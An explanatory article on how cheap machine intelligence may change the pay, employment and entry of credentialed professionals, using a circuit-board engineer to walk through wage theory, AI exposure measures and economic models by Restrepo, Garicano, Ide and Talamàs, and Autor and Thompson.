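# Cheap machine intelligence and the pay of credentialed professionals

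## What sets the price of professional work

*Credentialed professionals* are workers whose jobs normally require a degree, licence or certificate, such as engineers, scientists, lawyers and accountants. Most of what they sell is *cognitive labour*, meaning paid work that produces information or a decision, such as code, a diagnosis, a design or a legal brief. Large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can write prose and code on request, now produce much of the same material, which used to come only from professionals. The price of model output of a given quality falls several-fold a year. Economists disagree about how this affects professionals' pay. Their disagreement depends on a few ideas about wages, which can be illustrated with an engineer who designs circuit boards for an electronics firm and earns $80 an hour.

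Her $80 an hour is good pay, but not unusual. The average American job paid $33.54 an hour in May 2025, according to the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Engineers averaged $57.52, software developers $71.20, and computer hardware engineers, her closest match, $78.21. She makes $166,400 over a standard year of 2,080 hours, and she costs her employer more than that because these figures leave out overtime and benefits.

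### Why an employer pays it

A firm pays for an hour of work because the hour brings in money. *The Theory of Labor Markets*, a chapter in an open university textbook, gives the usual formula, in which the value of an extra hour is the extra output it yields multiplied by the price of that output. If an engineer finishes a twentieth of a circuit board design in an hour, and a finished design sells for $1,600, her hour is worth $80. Demand for engineers therefore depends on demand for circuit boards. When customers want fewer boards, engineers' pay falls, however good the engineers are.

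An hour of engineering is worth more to a firm on some projects than on others. Suppose a firm's best project returns $130 for each hour of engineering, the next $100, the next $80 and the last $65. At a wage of $80, the firm staffs only the first three. If the wage dropped to $60, it would hire for the fourth as well.

The same list explains why scarcity raises pay. A national version would rank thousands of projects by what an hour of engineering would bring in. When engineers are few, employers fill only the projects at the top, and they bid against one another until pay reaches the value of the last project that gets an engineer. When there are more engineers, employers also fill projects further down the list, and pay falls from $80 to $65. Our engineer is still as useful on the $130 project, but nobody has to pay her even $80 if someone equally able will work for $65. Her pay depends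 on the value of the last hour hired, and therefore on how many people could do the work.

### Training, degrees and licences

The need for *expertise*, the ability to do tasks that most workers cannot do without training, limits the number of people who can do professional work. Designing a circuit board takes a degree and some years of practice. If demand for boards jumps this year, the extra engineers arrive four or five years later, and pay rises in the meantime. Slow training also hurts professionals when demand falls, because someone with ten years in circuit design cannot quickly retrain for other work.

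Whether a task counts as expert work depends on the job. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, David Autor and Neil Thompson of MIT give the example of proofreading, which is an inexpert task for a professor and an expert one for an editorial assistant. Basic coding may be routine for a senior software engineer but the main skill a junior engineer has to offer.

A *credential* (a degree, certificate or licence) is either evidence of expertise or permission to use it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages* defines a certification as a credential that a private body issues to show that someone has the skill for a job, and a licence as one that a government agency awards to give legal authority to work in an occupation. A degree is mostly a filter that employers choose to apply. In 2025, 71.3% of healthcare practitioners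 and technical workers held a licence, as did 59.8% of people in legal occupations, compared with 19.1% in architecture and engineering and 6.4% in computer and mathematical jobs. So our engineer probably has no licence, and her scarcity depends on how long the work takes to learn and what employers ask for.

A *wage premium* is the extra pay that one group earns over another. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*, full-time workers with a licence had median earnings of $1,450 a week in 2025, 28% more than the $1,131 earned by those with neither licence nor certificate. This raw comparison covers very different jobs, from surgeons to shop assistants. Within architecture and engineering the premium is about 10%, and in computer and mathematical jobs people with licences earn about 9% *less* than people with neither credential.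 Bailey and Belfield (2018), in *The Impact of Occupational Licensing on Labor Market Outcomes of College-Educated Workers*, found that among graduates licences go with significantly higher earnings and certificates do not. The paper leaves open whether the licence signals a more productive worker or simply keeps competitors out. A machine that matched the worker's ability would compete away a premium based on productivity, but a premium based on keeping competitors out would last until the law changed.

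### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study technology treat a job as a bundle of *tasks*, or separable pieces of work, and seldom ask whether a machine can do the whole job. Our engineer's 40-hour week might consist of 12 hours of circuit simulation, 10 of writing test scripts and documents, 6 of reviewing colleagues' designs, 8 of talking to customers and suppliers, and 4 of working on a prototype at the bench.

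AI can *automate* a task, doing it in place of a person, or *augment* a person who still does it. For example, an engineer can ask AI for a test script and use what comes back, or write the script herself and take suggestions along the way. One job can include both, and automating one task may help with the others. Whether a firm should automate a task can also depend on the tasks next to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and shows that a firm may do best to automate a step that people do better than AI, if the steps on either side are already automated.

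*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with (potential exposure) or that people already use it for (observed exposure). The standard measure of potential exposure comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Suppose our engineer's documents and scripts score 1 and her simulations score 0.5, because a model would need a connection to the simulator. Weighting the scores by hours gives 16 of her 40 hours, a potential exposure of 40%.

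The estimate depends heavily on that 0.5 weight. Her exposure is 25% if software that does not exist yet gets no credit, and 55% if it gets full credit. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which rebuilds such an index with newer models, traces its largest difference from the 2023 benchmark to the choice of weight and concludes that no data can settle that choice.

Observed exposure is usually far lower. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured it from records of how people use Claude at work, giving automated tasks full weight and augmented ones half. If our engineer uses AI only to help with her documents and scripts, she scores 5 hours out of 40, or 12.5%. For computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, Anthropic put potential exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Law and habit explain part of the gap. For example, a model could in theory speed up authorising drug refills,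 but Anthropic saw nobody using Claude for it. Both measures are limited, since the potential score reflects models from early 2023 and the observed score covers only one company's customers.

Neither number is a forecast of lost jobs. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas complains that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing, when the measure only records where AI could be of use.

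### Pay, jobs and entry

"What will AI do to engineers?" combines at least three questions, about pay per person, the number of jobs, and whether beginners can enter the profession. These can change independently, but people treat them as one question because all three get worse at once in an ordinary recession.

Say the electronics firm has 90 experienced engineers paid $80 and ten first-year graduate engineers paid $45, and hires ten new graduates every spring.

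Pay could fall without any loss of jobs. New software takes over the hardest calculations, so people with shorter technical training can now do the rest of the job, and plenty of them would do it for $60. The firm still has the same boards to design, so it keeps its 100 posts and its spring intake, but it freezes raises and offers experienced new hires $60.

Or the number of jobs could fall while pay stays the same. Each engineer gets a quarter more done and customers order no more boards, so 80 people can do the work of 100. The firm offers early retirement to twenty older engineers. It keeps hiring graduates, and it still pays $80 because the firm across town does.

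Graduates could be shut out of a profession even if nothing else changed. Suppose AI now runs the simulations that used to keep first-years busy, so the firm stops hiring graduates and fills each vacancy with an experienced engineer from a competitor. It still has 100 engineers and the rate is still $80, but average pay rises from $76.50 to $80 without anyone getting a raise. Economists call this a *composition effect*, a change in average pay that comes only from a change in who is employed. The arrangement cannot last if every firm adopts it because, as Autor and Thompson point out, firms cannot all hire only people who gained their experience elsewhere. But it could last long enough to keep out several years of graduates.

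Computers took over much of the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980. Autor and Thompson report that accounting clerks' wages then rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%, and that inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Pay and employment moved in opposite directions in both occupations, so neither measure alone shows how an occupation fared.

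Entry is the easiest of these outcomes to miss, because unemployment surveys classify unemployed people by their last occupation, and a graduate who has never had a job has none. Anthropic notes that such people may also leave the labour force, so an occupation can stop hiring beginners without its unemployment rate rising.

### The repricing claim and two replies

*Repricing* is a lasting change in what the market pays for a kind of work, not in how many people do it. The repricing claim is that if machines supply the same output for less, the price of the human output falls too. Suppose an AI service charges $4 for a simulation that takes our engineer an hour. No customer who knows this will pay $80 for hers. In terms of the ranked list of projects, the service has the same effect as many new engineers who would accept $4 an hour for simulations, and it can supply more simulations without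 anyone first earning a four-year degree.

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) finds this reasoning among those most alarmed about jobs. They expect employers to prefer systems that do many tasks at a lower price, run around the clock and incur no payroll taxes. Some economists formalise the argument as a ceiling on pay, set by the cost of the computing that would do the same work. The most dramatic popular version is a 2026 scenario from the firm Citrini in which the whole premium on human intelligence disappears, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*.

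One reply is that the work that remains may be worth more. Without the simulations to run, our engineer has 12 hours a week to spend on reviewing designs and finding out what customers need. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, models a job's output as the product of how well each task is done. A perfect simulation of the wrong board is worth nothing, so better work on the specification raises the value of everything else, and in the model a worker's income can rise when machines take over part of the job. This holds only if some tasks remain, since, as Imas says, a worker whose tasks are all done by AI has nothing left to concentrate on. Autor and Thompson add that the effect depends on expertise, with pay rising if the hard tasks remain and falling if the easy ones do.

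The other reply is that customers may buy more of what becomes cheaper. A board design takes our engineer 20 hours and sells for $1,600. Suppose AI cuts that to 10 hours and the price to $800. If orders stay the same, the firm needs half the engineering hours; if they double, it needs as many as before; and if they triple, it has to hire. The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. In this example, engineering hours rise if the elasticity is above one and fall if it is below one. In Tawil's example of an elasticity below one, four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises, but three jobs are lost because shoppers do not buy more groceries when the till is automatic.

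The two replies address different parts of the worry, since the work that remains mainly affects pay and demand mainly affects the number of jobs. Neither alone does much to help the first-year graduate whose job was to run the simulations.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has limits. An economic model can show which conditions make pay rise or fall, but not whether those conditions hold. Price data show how cheap machine output is, and so how much it could push down wages. An experiment that gives AI to some professionals and not others can isolate its effect on their speed and quality, but cannot show what happens to pay once everyone has the tool. Payroll records can reveal changes in hiring early, by age and occupation, though those changes may have causes other than AI. Wage data measure changes in pay directly but slowly, and changes in the mix of workers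 can distort them. Studies of a single occupation supply detail that averages hide, but the occupation may be unusual. Forecasts record what informed people expect, which may turn out to be wrong.

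## Theory: pay limited by the cost of doing the work with computers

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) asks in *We Won't be Missed* what happens to pay once the cost of computing caps it in every job. The chapter, written for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume on AI, is pure theory and uses no wage data.

The theory rests on two premises. The first is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Restrepo defines as a way to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. He includes physical work, done by machines that computers control, and even therapy, because he thinks enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. The second is that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit.

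### The compute-equivalent wage

For any task, the amount of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute the economy spends on the task, and α is the compute it takes to replicate one hour of human work. If α is 60 units, then 600 units of compute do as much as ten hours of human work. For a task that nobody knows how to automate, α is infinite.

Restrepo calls a task a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an endless rise in its value. His examples include energy, logistics and science. He calls other work, such as hospitality and design, *supplementary*, and suggests that academic economics belongs in this group too. In the long run, computers work on every bottleneck task.

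Restrepo argues that people cannot permanently keep the work AI is relatively worst at if compute keeps growing. Trade theory seems to suggest they might, since two countries gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well. But if AI made the bread and people made the wine, bread output would grow with compute while wine output stayed the same, and eventually it would be profitable to move some compute into wine.

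Once computers work on all the bottlenecks, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves:

wage of skill s = A × CEU(s)

A is the price of a unit of compute. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the α of the task that needs the most compute among those that people with skill s can do.

If a unit of compute costs $1, and replicating an hour of the circuit-board engineer's work takes 5 units for writing documents, 20 for dealing with suppliers and 60 for design review, then computers can do these tasks for $5, $20 and $60 an hour. She will spend all her time on design review and earn $60 an hour. If she asked for $70, her employer would rent the compute instead. If her employer offered $50, a competitor could offer her more and still spend less than the $60 it would pay for compute. Her ability to write documents no longer adds to her pay, which is $20 less than her old rate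 of $80.

Her pay stays above zero because compute is not free. Each hour she works frees 60 units of compute for other uses, even if computers are better than she is at everything. But her pay does not keep up with output. The economy grows by adding compute, and the price of a unit settles at a constant level. Doubling the number of data centres would eventually about double output, but she would still save 60 units an hour.

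Labour's share of national income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and a long-run limit of perhaps 10^54 for all computers. Ten billion brains at 10^18 each would total 10^28, a negligible fraction of that limit.

Now suppose demand from a new use doubles the price of compute to $2 a unit. Replicating her three tasks then costs $10, $40 and $120. Her pay can rise to $120 an hour even if her skills don't improve, provided customers value a design review that highly. If they value it at only $100, she earns $100, and computers cost too much to use for the task. Either way she benefits from expensive compute, as the owner of a data centre does.

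In this model, pay does not have to collapse just because AI gets several times cheaper each year. Suppose every task in the economy comes to need half as much compute. Her pay ceiling falls from $60 to $30, but everything that computers make also costs half as much, so $30 buys what $60 used to. She loses ground only if the cost of replicating design review falls faster than the cost of replicating other work. This assumes that computers make everything she buys. Today her rent and groceries would not halve in price, so a lower ceiling would be a real loss.

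People in supplementary work may keep their jobs because automating the work would cost more than paying them. For example, replicating an hour of a hotel receptionist's work might take $40 of compute when she earns $25. In the model, such workers have stable employment, but their wages can't keep growing, because the receptionist's employer would switch to computers if her wage rose above $40.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) also links pay to the price of AI, using a different model from Restrepo's. In that model, workers who compete with AI earn exactly its price, while the pay of workers who help to build it grows faster than output.

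### Gradual and sudden transitions

How pay reaches its long-run level depends on what limits automation. People may already know how to automate the work but find compute too expensive. In that case, automation starts with the task that needs the least compute and moves to tasks that need more as the price of compute falls. These illustrative figures for the engineer follow the pattern in the model.

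| Price of a unit of compute | Documents (5 units) | Suppliers (20 units) | Design review (60 units) | Her hourly pay | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $100 | $400 | $1,200 | $80 | All three tasks |
| $16 | $80 | $320 | $960 | $80 | Starts to hand over documents |
| $15 | $75 | $300 | $900 | $75 | Writes no more documents |
| $4.50 | $22.50 | $90 | $270 | $90 | Starts to hand over suppliers |
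| $4 | $20 | $80 | $240 | $80 | Only reviews designs |
| $1.60 | $8 | $32 | $96 | $96 | Computers begin reviewing too |
| $1 | $5 | $20 | $60 | $60 | Reviews designs alongside computers |

A professional's pay falls while she and computers both do a task, because her employer can always switch to compute, which keeps getting cheaper. Her pay recovers after she leaves the task, because growing output elsewhere makes her remaining work more valuable. These shifts are all gradual, and she has time to change what she does.

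The other possibility is that compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate the task. Suppose compute already costs $1 a unit when someone works out how to automate writing documents, and every firm adopts the method at once. Her pay may jump if cheaper documents bring in many more orders for boards, or drop suddenly if the saving is small and everyone who used to write documents moves into the other tasks.

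Eventually only design review needs a person. Boards still need reviews and everything else about them has become cheap, so a reviewer might earn $150 an hour. When someone automates review as well, her pay drops to $60 at once, because she has no other task to move to. The order of automation doesn't affect her final pay. If someone had automated design review first and dealing with suppliers last, she would have lost her premium on suppliers and gone back to reviewing designs for $60.

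A pay rise during this kind of transition is therefore poor evidence that a profession is safe. Workers earn the $150 because they do the last human step in the process, and it lasts until the next breakthrough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar premium for hard-to-measure work, where pay rises with the productivity of the whole economy until someone finds a way to measure the results, then collapses towards the cost of compute.

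Restrepo expects the actual path to mix the two. In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Fortune's account of the chapter, Lichtenberg (2026) judges the present closer to the sudden kind and points to the high pay of electricians and other trades. Construction workers on data-centre projects earn about 32% more than those on other sites. That gap fits the model, but an ordinary building boom could also explain it.

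### Scientists

Restrepo treats scientists separately because their work raises the productivity of everyone else. The level of technology, Z, multiplies output and grows through research. Ideas get harder to find as Z rises, at a rate β. Without AI, the number of researchers, and so the size of the population, limits how fast technology can improve. With AGI, compute can do research too, and he adds the work of scientists and computers in the same units.

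If a research programme has a million units of compute and ten scientists, each of whom can replace 1,000 units, the scientists supply about 1% of the research effort. If compute grows tenfold and the number of scientists stays the same, their share falls to about 0.1%. Each scientist is as useful as before, but losing all ten would barely reduce the programme's total research effort.

Their research still changes the outlook for pay. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 30%. By the output equation, wages grow at the same 10% rate as technology, because each unit of compute that a worker saves can produce more. So pay need not be flat in the long run, though labour's share of income still falls towards zero.

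Restrepo also finds that an economy behind the scientific frontier should give research a larger share of compute early on than later. If it does, scientists could face competition from computers sooner than many less skilled workers do. But the model does not include experiments that take months no matter how much compute is available.

### Why total wages do not fall, and when they might

Restrepo's most hopeful result is that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as without it. The proof uses a hypothetical "no-AGI zone". Suppose average pay was $40 an hour before AGI, and a representative 1% of workers move to a place where they produce as they did before. There they would make an average of $40 an hour. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding, which in a competitive market equals their wage. If their average wage had fallen to $35, the move would raise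 total output by $5 for each hour they work, so it would already have happened in a competitive economy. Average pay with AGI must therefore be at least $40.

The argument assumes that markets pay people what they add to output and that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. It also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning the zone loses nothing by being small, so 1% of the workers can make 1% of the old output. The result covers only total wages, so engineers can lose while others gain.

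The assumption about scarce inputs is the easiest to attack. Workers in the zone would need land and energy, and the AI economy would bid for both. Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails for wages alone. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such inputs, and that wages and the returns to land together would still rise. That combined gain would be less help to a worker who rents her home. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast discussion of the chapter, the economists Benzell and Fradkin illustrate the objection with a forest where the proof assumes anyone can cut wood, but a powerful AI might need the wood first. Benzell still gives a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today.

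In *Discussion*, a formal reply in the NBER volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain to workers "much less assured". Their main reason is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, while today's workers already earn more because of computers. Full automation could therefore lower pay from today's level even if the proof is right. Restrepo's own account of the sudden transition allows total wages to drop along the way, as long as they stay above their level before any AI. Thompson and his coauthors also doubt that owners of AI would keep paying workers what they add to output if great wealth gave those owners overwhelming political power.

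Another objection is that people value some work because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues point out that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because spectators pay to see human struggle. They grant that this hardly matters for growth, which needs only some tasks to expand. It could, however, matter for pay. Restrepo answers in his conference slides that even an art form of unlimited value would support growing wages for only a select few.

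They also question constant returns, because rare minerals could hold back growth however much compute there is, and because people shift their spending towards things such as healthcare and education as they get richer.

The most important objection for the next few decades is that compute may not become abundant as soon as expected. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Between 2014 and 2023, language models gained 22,000-fold from better algorithms and 45-fold from better hardware, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. Many tasks still cost far more to do with AI than with people. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that human workers would stay cheaper at computer vision tasks for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Language-model prices have fallen faster than that, so the estimate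 is a weak guide to desk work.

Restrepo's ceiling would also fail if some essential task could never be automated. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies this possibility to physical work, which often needs far more computing than reasoning does. In his numerical example, computers take over the cognitive half of the economy after 11.5 years and the physical half after about 92. Labour keeps half of all income in between, and would keep it permanently if the physical work could never be automated. Bara wrongly says that Restrepo assumes the same automation cost for every task. That cost, α, already varies by task in Restrepo's model, but Bara allows it to stay infinite for some tasks. His inputs are rough guesses, and the result protects only physical workers, so a lawyer would have to switch to physical work to benefit.

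### Whether AI can work alone

Restrepo's AGI systems need no human help, but much of today's AI works with a person in charge. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) shows that this difference can reverse who gains.

In the model, people in a firm solve the problems they can and pass on the rest. A person's knowledge is the share of problems she can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work, and more knowledgeable "solvers" handle the exceptions, roughly as associates and partners do in a law firm. Helping takes up a solver's time, so knowledge is scarce. AI has a fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run as many copies as the available compute allows.

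*Autonomous* AI can both give advice and do routine work itself. If a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of problems alone, a unit of compute rents for $80 as long as there are more problems than compute to tackle them. Because of the compute ceiling, a person who also solves 80% earns $80 too. AI always leaves her worse off, because firms previously paid her more than she could produce alone.

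In one worked case with a capable AI, from a 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs find that people who can solve fewer than 63% of problems gain because they get cheap expert help, and people who can solve more than 95% gain because they get cheap assistants. Those in between lose. They are the competent professionals whose training took them to about the AI's level.

A weaker autonomous AI hurts beginners instead. It competes with them for routine work, and the best solvers stop working with them and supervise AI. Ide and Talamàs see a parallel in investment banks, where researchers have found junior analysts increasingly cut off from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that juniors used to help with.

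*Non-autonomous* AI, which can only advise people, instead helps the least knowledgeable most, because it doesn't compete for their work. The most knowledgeable earn less than they would with autonomous AI, which could do their routine work. Total output is also lower, because there are too few people to advise and some compute goes unused. A regulator who required a person in every job would give up some output for more equal pay.

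This also limits what we can learn from studies of AI assistants. Many find that novices improve most, which is consistent with the model, but the model does not predict the same result for AI that does the whole job.

The analysis so far assumes that problems outnumber the compute available to work on them. *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, another NBER chapter (Garicano 2025), extends the model to show who earns what when compute outgrows the problems. Suppose the problems are orders, each worth $100 if done correctly, that AI alone gets 80% of them right, and that asking an expert takes half as long as doing an order.

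If AI is autonomous, it attempts every order. Compute is so plentiful that it rents for nothing, and orders are scarce. Whoever owns the orders, perhaps a firm with an exclusive contract, collects $80 on each. AI solves 80% of them, so an engineer who can solve 79% has no job. One who can solve 90% supervises ten orders at a time. AI fails on two of them and she rescues one, so she earns $100. An engineer who can solve 85% earns only $50. Pay now depends on how much better than the AI an engineer is, so it falls as the AI improves. If AI reaches 85%, the first engineer's pay drops to about $67 and the second engineer's drops to nothing.

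If every order needs a person, for judgement or because someone has to be accountable, human time is scarce and all the income goes to labour. With free advice from AI, an engineer who could solve 40% of problems alone and one who could solve 70% both solve 80%, and each earn about $80. One who can solve 90% alone still earns more, but by much less than before. Garicano gives radiology as a real example of such a profession.

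Jobs will disappear only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available orders, and new orders are expensive to create. Creating an order means turning a vague need into a task that someone can specify, check and pay for. If creating one costs $30 and AI can deliver $80 of value by filling it, firms will keep creating orders until compute is scarce again and the amount needed to fill an order rents for $50. People's time then has value because it saves compute. If creating an order costs $80 or more, firms will stop creating them. Garicano concludes that cheaper checking and clearer liability rules would help to protect pay.

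Specialists with different skills can earn well above the cost of compute by working together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example with six programmers who cannot write and six writers who cannot program. A firm of programmers alone pays each of them 1.49, in units where a copy of an AI costs 1 to run. When the writers join, everyone earns 4.13, although no one's skills have improved. Such a team can outperform an AI that is more capable than any of its members, because the members have different weaknesses, while copies of one model all have the same ones.

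That protection lasts while large groups of AI agents coordinate badly. If they learned to coordinate better than people do, firms made up mostly of AI could grow very large and undercut human ones. In the model, jobs disappear gradually when AI replaces people inside mixed firms and suddenly when AI firms outcompete human firms. Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and judge that current AI still coordinates fairly poorly. OpenAI runs thousands of agents on open mathematical problems, but even there, agents trained together easily end up working separately.

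## Theory: pay set by the expertise that is left and by demand

In Restrepo's model, an engineer can drop any task that computers do more cheaply and spend her whole week on design review. Few jobs let workers drop tasks so freely. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume instead that a worker has to do every task that isn't automated, so only people who can do the hardest of those tasks can hold the job. The worker's pay then depends on whether automation removes the easy tasks or the hard ones.

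### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Their model ranks tasks by difficulty. A person can do every task up to her own level of expertise and none above it. Each occupation includes some *generic* tasks, such as greeting customers, which need no training and cannot be done by machines. Automation begins with the easiest tasks that do need training and moves on to harder ones.

Suppose the circuit-board engineer's expertise is 60 on a scale of 100, and the hardest task in her job also requires 60. When automation reaches 40, machines do all the trained work below that level and leave her the rest. She finishes more designs, and nobody with expertise under 60 can compete for the job, so her pay rises. It keeps rising as automation rises to 59. At 60, machines can do the last task that needed her training. Anyone can do the remaining work, so newcomers enter and her pay drops in one step to the rate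 for unskilled work.

Pay follows a similar path in Restrepo's sudden transition, but there the engineer loses out to cheap compute rather than to people who can now do her job without her training.

Automation can take over either the easy or the hard tasks in a job, and the paper's predictions for real occupations cover both cases. If a job loses easy tasks, the average expertise it demands goes up, pay rises and fewer people qualify, while losing hard tasks lowers pay and lets more people in. In the formal model, though, the number of people in a job that loses easy tasks stays the same, and falls only relative to occupations that have opened up. Automating an engineer's documents, for example, does not disqualify anyone who could already design boards. The pool would shrink if employers used to hire people who were excellent at the documents and only passable at the design.

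### The clerks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose pay and numbers moved in opposite directions after 1980, lost different kinds of task to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, such as recording transactions, and kept the problems and decisions that need specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, which included working out prices and flagging goods that had fallen below a government support price. They kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson give these figures, with pay in constant dollars:

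| | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Employed, 1980 | Employed, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Inventory clerks initially earned $1.23 an hour more than workers in the other job, but ended up earning $5.74 an hour less. Both jobs would have appeared equally at risk on a measure of exposure.

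Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture slides give another pair of examples, taxi drivers and proofreaders. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew by 249%, compared with 49% for other occupations, while their pay grew by 16%, compared with 20% for other occupations. The number of proofreaders fell by 60% and their pay rose by 44%. Satellite navigation removed the need to know a city's streets, which had been the expert part of driving a taxi. But ride-hailing apps also brought in many drivers during those years, so navigation does not explain all of the growth in their number.

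### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

Autor and Thompson used the words in job descriptions to score how much expertise a task takes, so that they could test the idea on the whole economy. Specialists coin words for ideas that they use often and outsiders seldom need. For example, an economist says "elasticity" where most people would need a sentence. So a job that can't be described without such words is probably expert work.

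A word scores higher the less often it appears in American school and college texts and the fewer subjects it appears in. "Luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer than "color". "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and fiction, so it is a weaker sign of expertise. A task's score is the average of its words' scores, and an occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

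They then compared official task lists for 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to turn each task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could match tasks whose wording had changed. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as dropped, and 2018 tasks with no match in 1977 as new. Proofreaders, for example, no longer place "proof and copy side by side on reading board". From these lists they calculated the change in expertise for each of 303 occupations, and compared it with pay and employment in census data for 1980 and 2018.

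The score is crude. It ranks dental assistants above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much. Written descriptions of managers' duties sound vague, and among managers a higher score goes with slightly lower pay. Across all occupations, though, the score predicts pay well. An occupation one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and roughly half of the 2018 gap remains after allowing for workers' education.

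When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8% more than it otherwise would have, and its employment by about 5% less. When a job gained 10% more tasks, pay rose by 3.3% and employment by 14%. Autor and Thompson argue that more tasks increase demand for the occupation, which raises both pay and employment, while more expertise reduces the supply of people who can do the work, which raises pay but lowers employment.

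Tasks can come and go for many reasons, so they also tested one possible cause, the loss of routine tasks. Routine tasks fell from half of those listed in 1977 to less than a third in 2018. Using only the 1977 list, they calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar pay in 1980, but removing routine tasks would raise accounting clerks' expertise by about two standard deviations and lower payroll clerks' by about two. Pay then grew faster in occupations that stood to gain expertise and slower in those that stood to lose it.

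The same test works much less well for employment, which had almost no relation to the predicted gain in expertise across 300 occupations. A clear negative relation appears only after dropping four occupations: telephone operators, office machine operators, and two kinds of factory machine operator. All four shrank sharply, probably through a mix of automation and foreign trade. These occupations don't fit the model, which assumes that some human work always remains. Excluding them is a serious limitation, because many professionals fear that their own work will disappear.

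### What the history leaves open

Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson also could not separate pay increases for people who stayed in an occupation from changes in who worked there.

The model also assumes that demand for every occupation's output is elastic, so cheaper work always brings in more than enough new customers to make up for the lower price. Under this assumption, an occupation's relative employment can fall only because too few people are qualified. Another plausible explanation for the accounting clerks, acknowledged in a footnote, is that they became more productive, companies needed only so much bookkeeping, and jobs disappeared. Average pay could still have risen in that case if the most skilled clerks kept their jobs.

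The evidence also comes from software that follows written rules. Such software could not draft a contract or write another program, but language models can. Writing code is expert work for a junior programmer, so the paper's model predicts that automating it will lower junior programmers' pay and make their job easier to enter. For senior programmers, it predicts higher pay and harder entry. According to the lecture slides, the paper "predicts the past" and forecasting is left to newer work.

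Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, provide some evidence on AI itself. They studied 5,414 multinational firms, some of which adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed, and a review made adoption easier, so the timing of reviews works rather like random assignment. Adopters hired fewer junior software engineers. They hired as many experienced ones as before, but the new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and more often held a master's degree or doctorate. This is what one would expect if the job had come to demand more expertise, and it does not fit the idea that automating a beginner's hardest task lets people with less training do the job. The results concern hiring, so they do not test the prediction about pay.

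### How much more customers buy

The number of jobs depends heavily on the elasticity that Autor and Thompson assume. Suppose AI halves the human hours needed for each unit of work, and the price halves too. With an elasticity of ε, customers buy 2^ε times as much. Each unit takes half the hours, so total hours change by a factor of

2^ε × ½ = 2^(ε−1)

If ε is 0.5, the factor is 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so a firm that had 100 engineers would need 71. If ε is 1.5, the factor is 2^0.5, or 1.41, and the firm would need 141. The gap widens as the work gets cheaper. If hours and price both fell to a tenth, the firm would need 32 engineers with ε at 0.5 and 316 with ε at 1.5.

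Optimists about professional jobs often appeal to the *Jevons paradox*. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using in many more places. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, suggested that cheaper code might likewise bring in so many custom projects that demand for engineers would rise. Willison (2026) warned that some companies have a commercial interest in believing this. GitLab, whose share price had halved in a year, sells tools to programming teams, so its business depends on there being more programmers.

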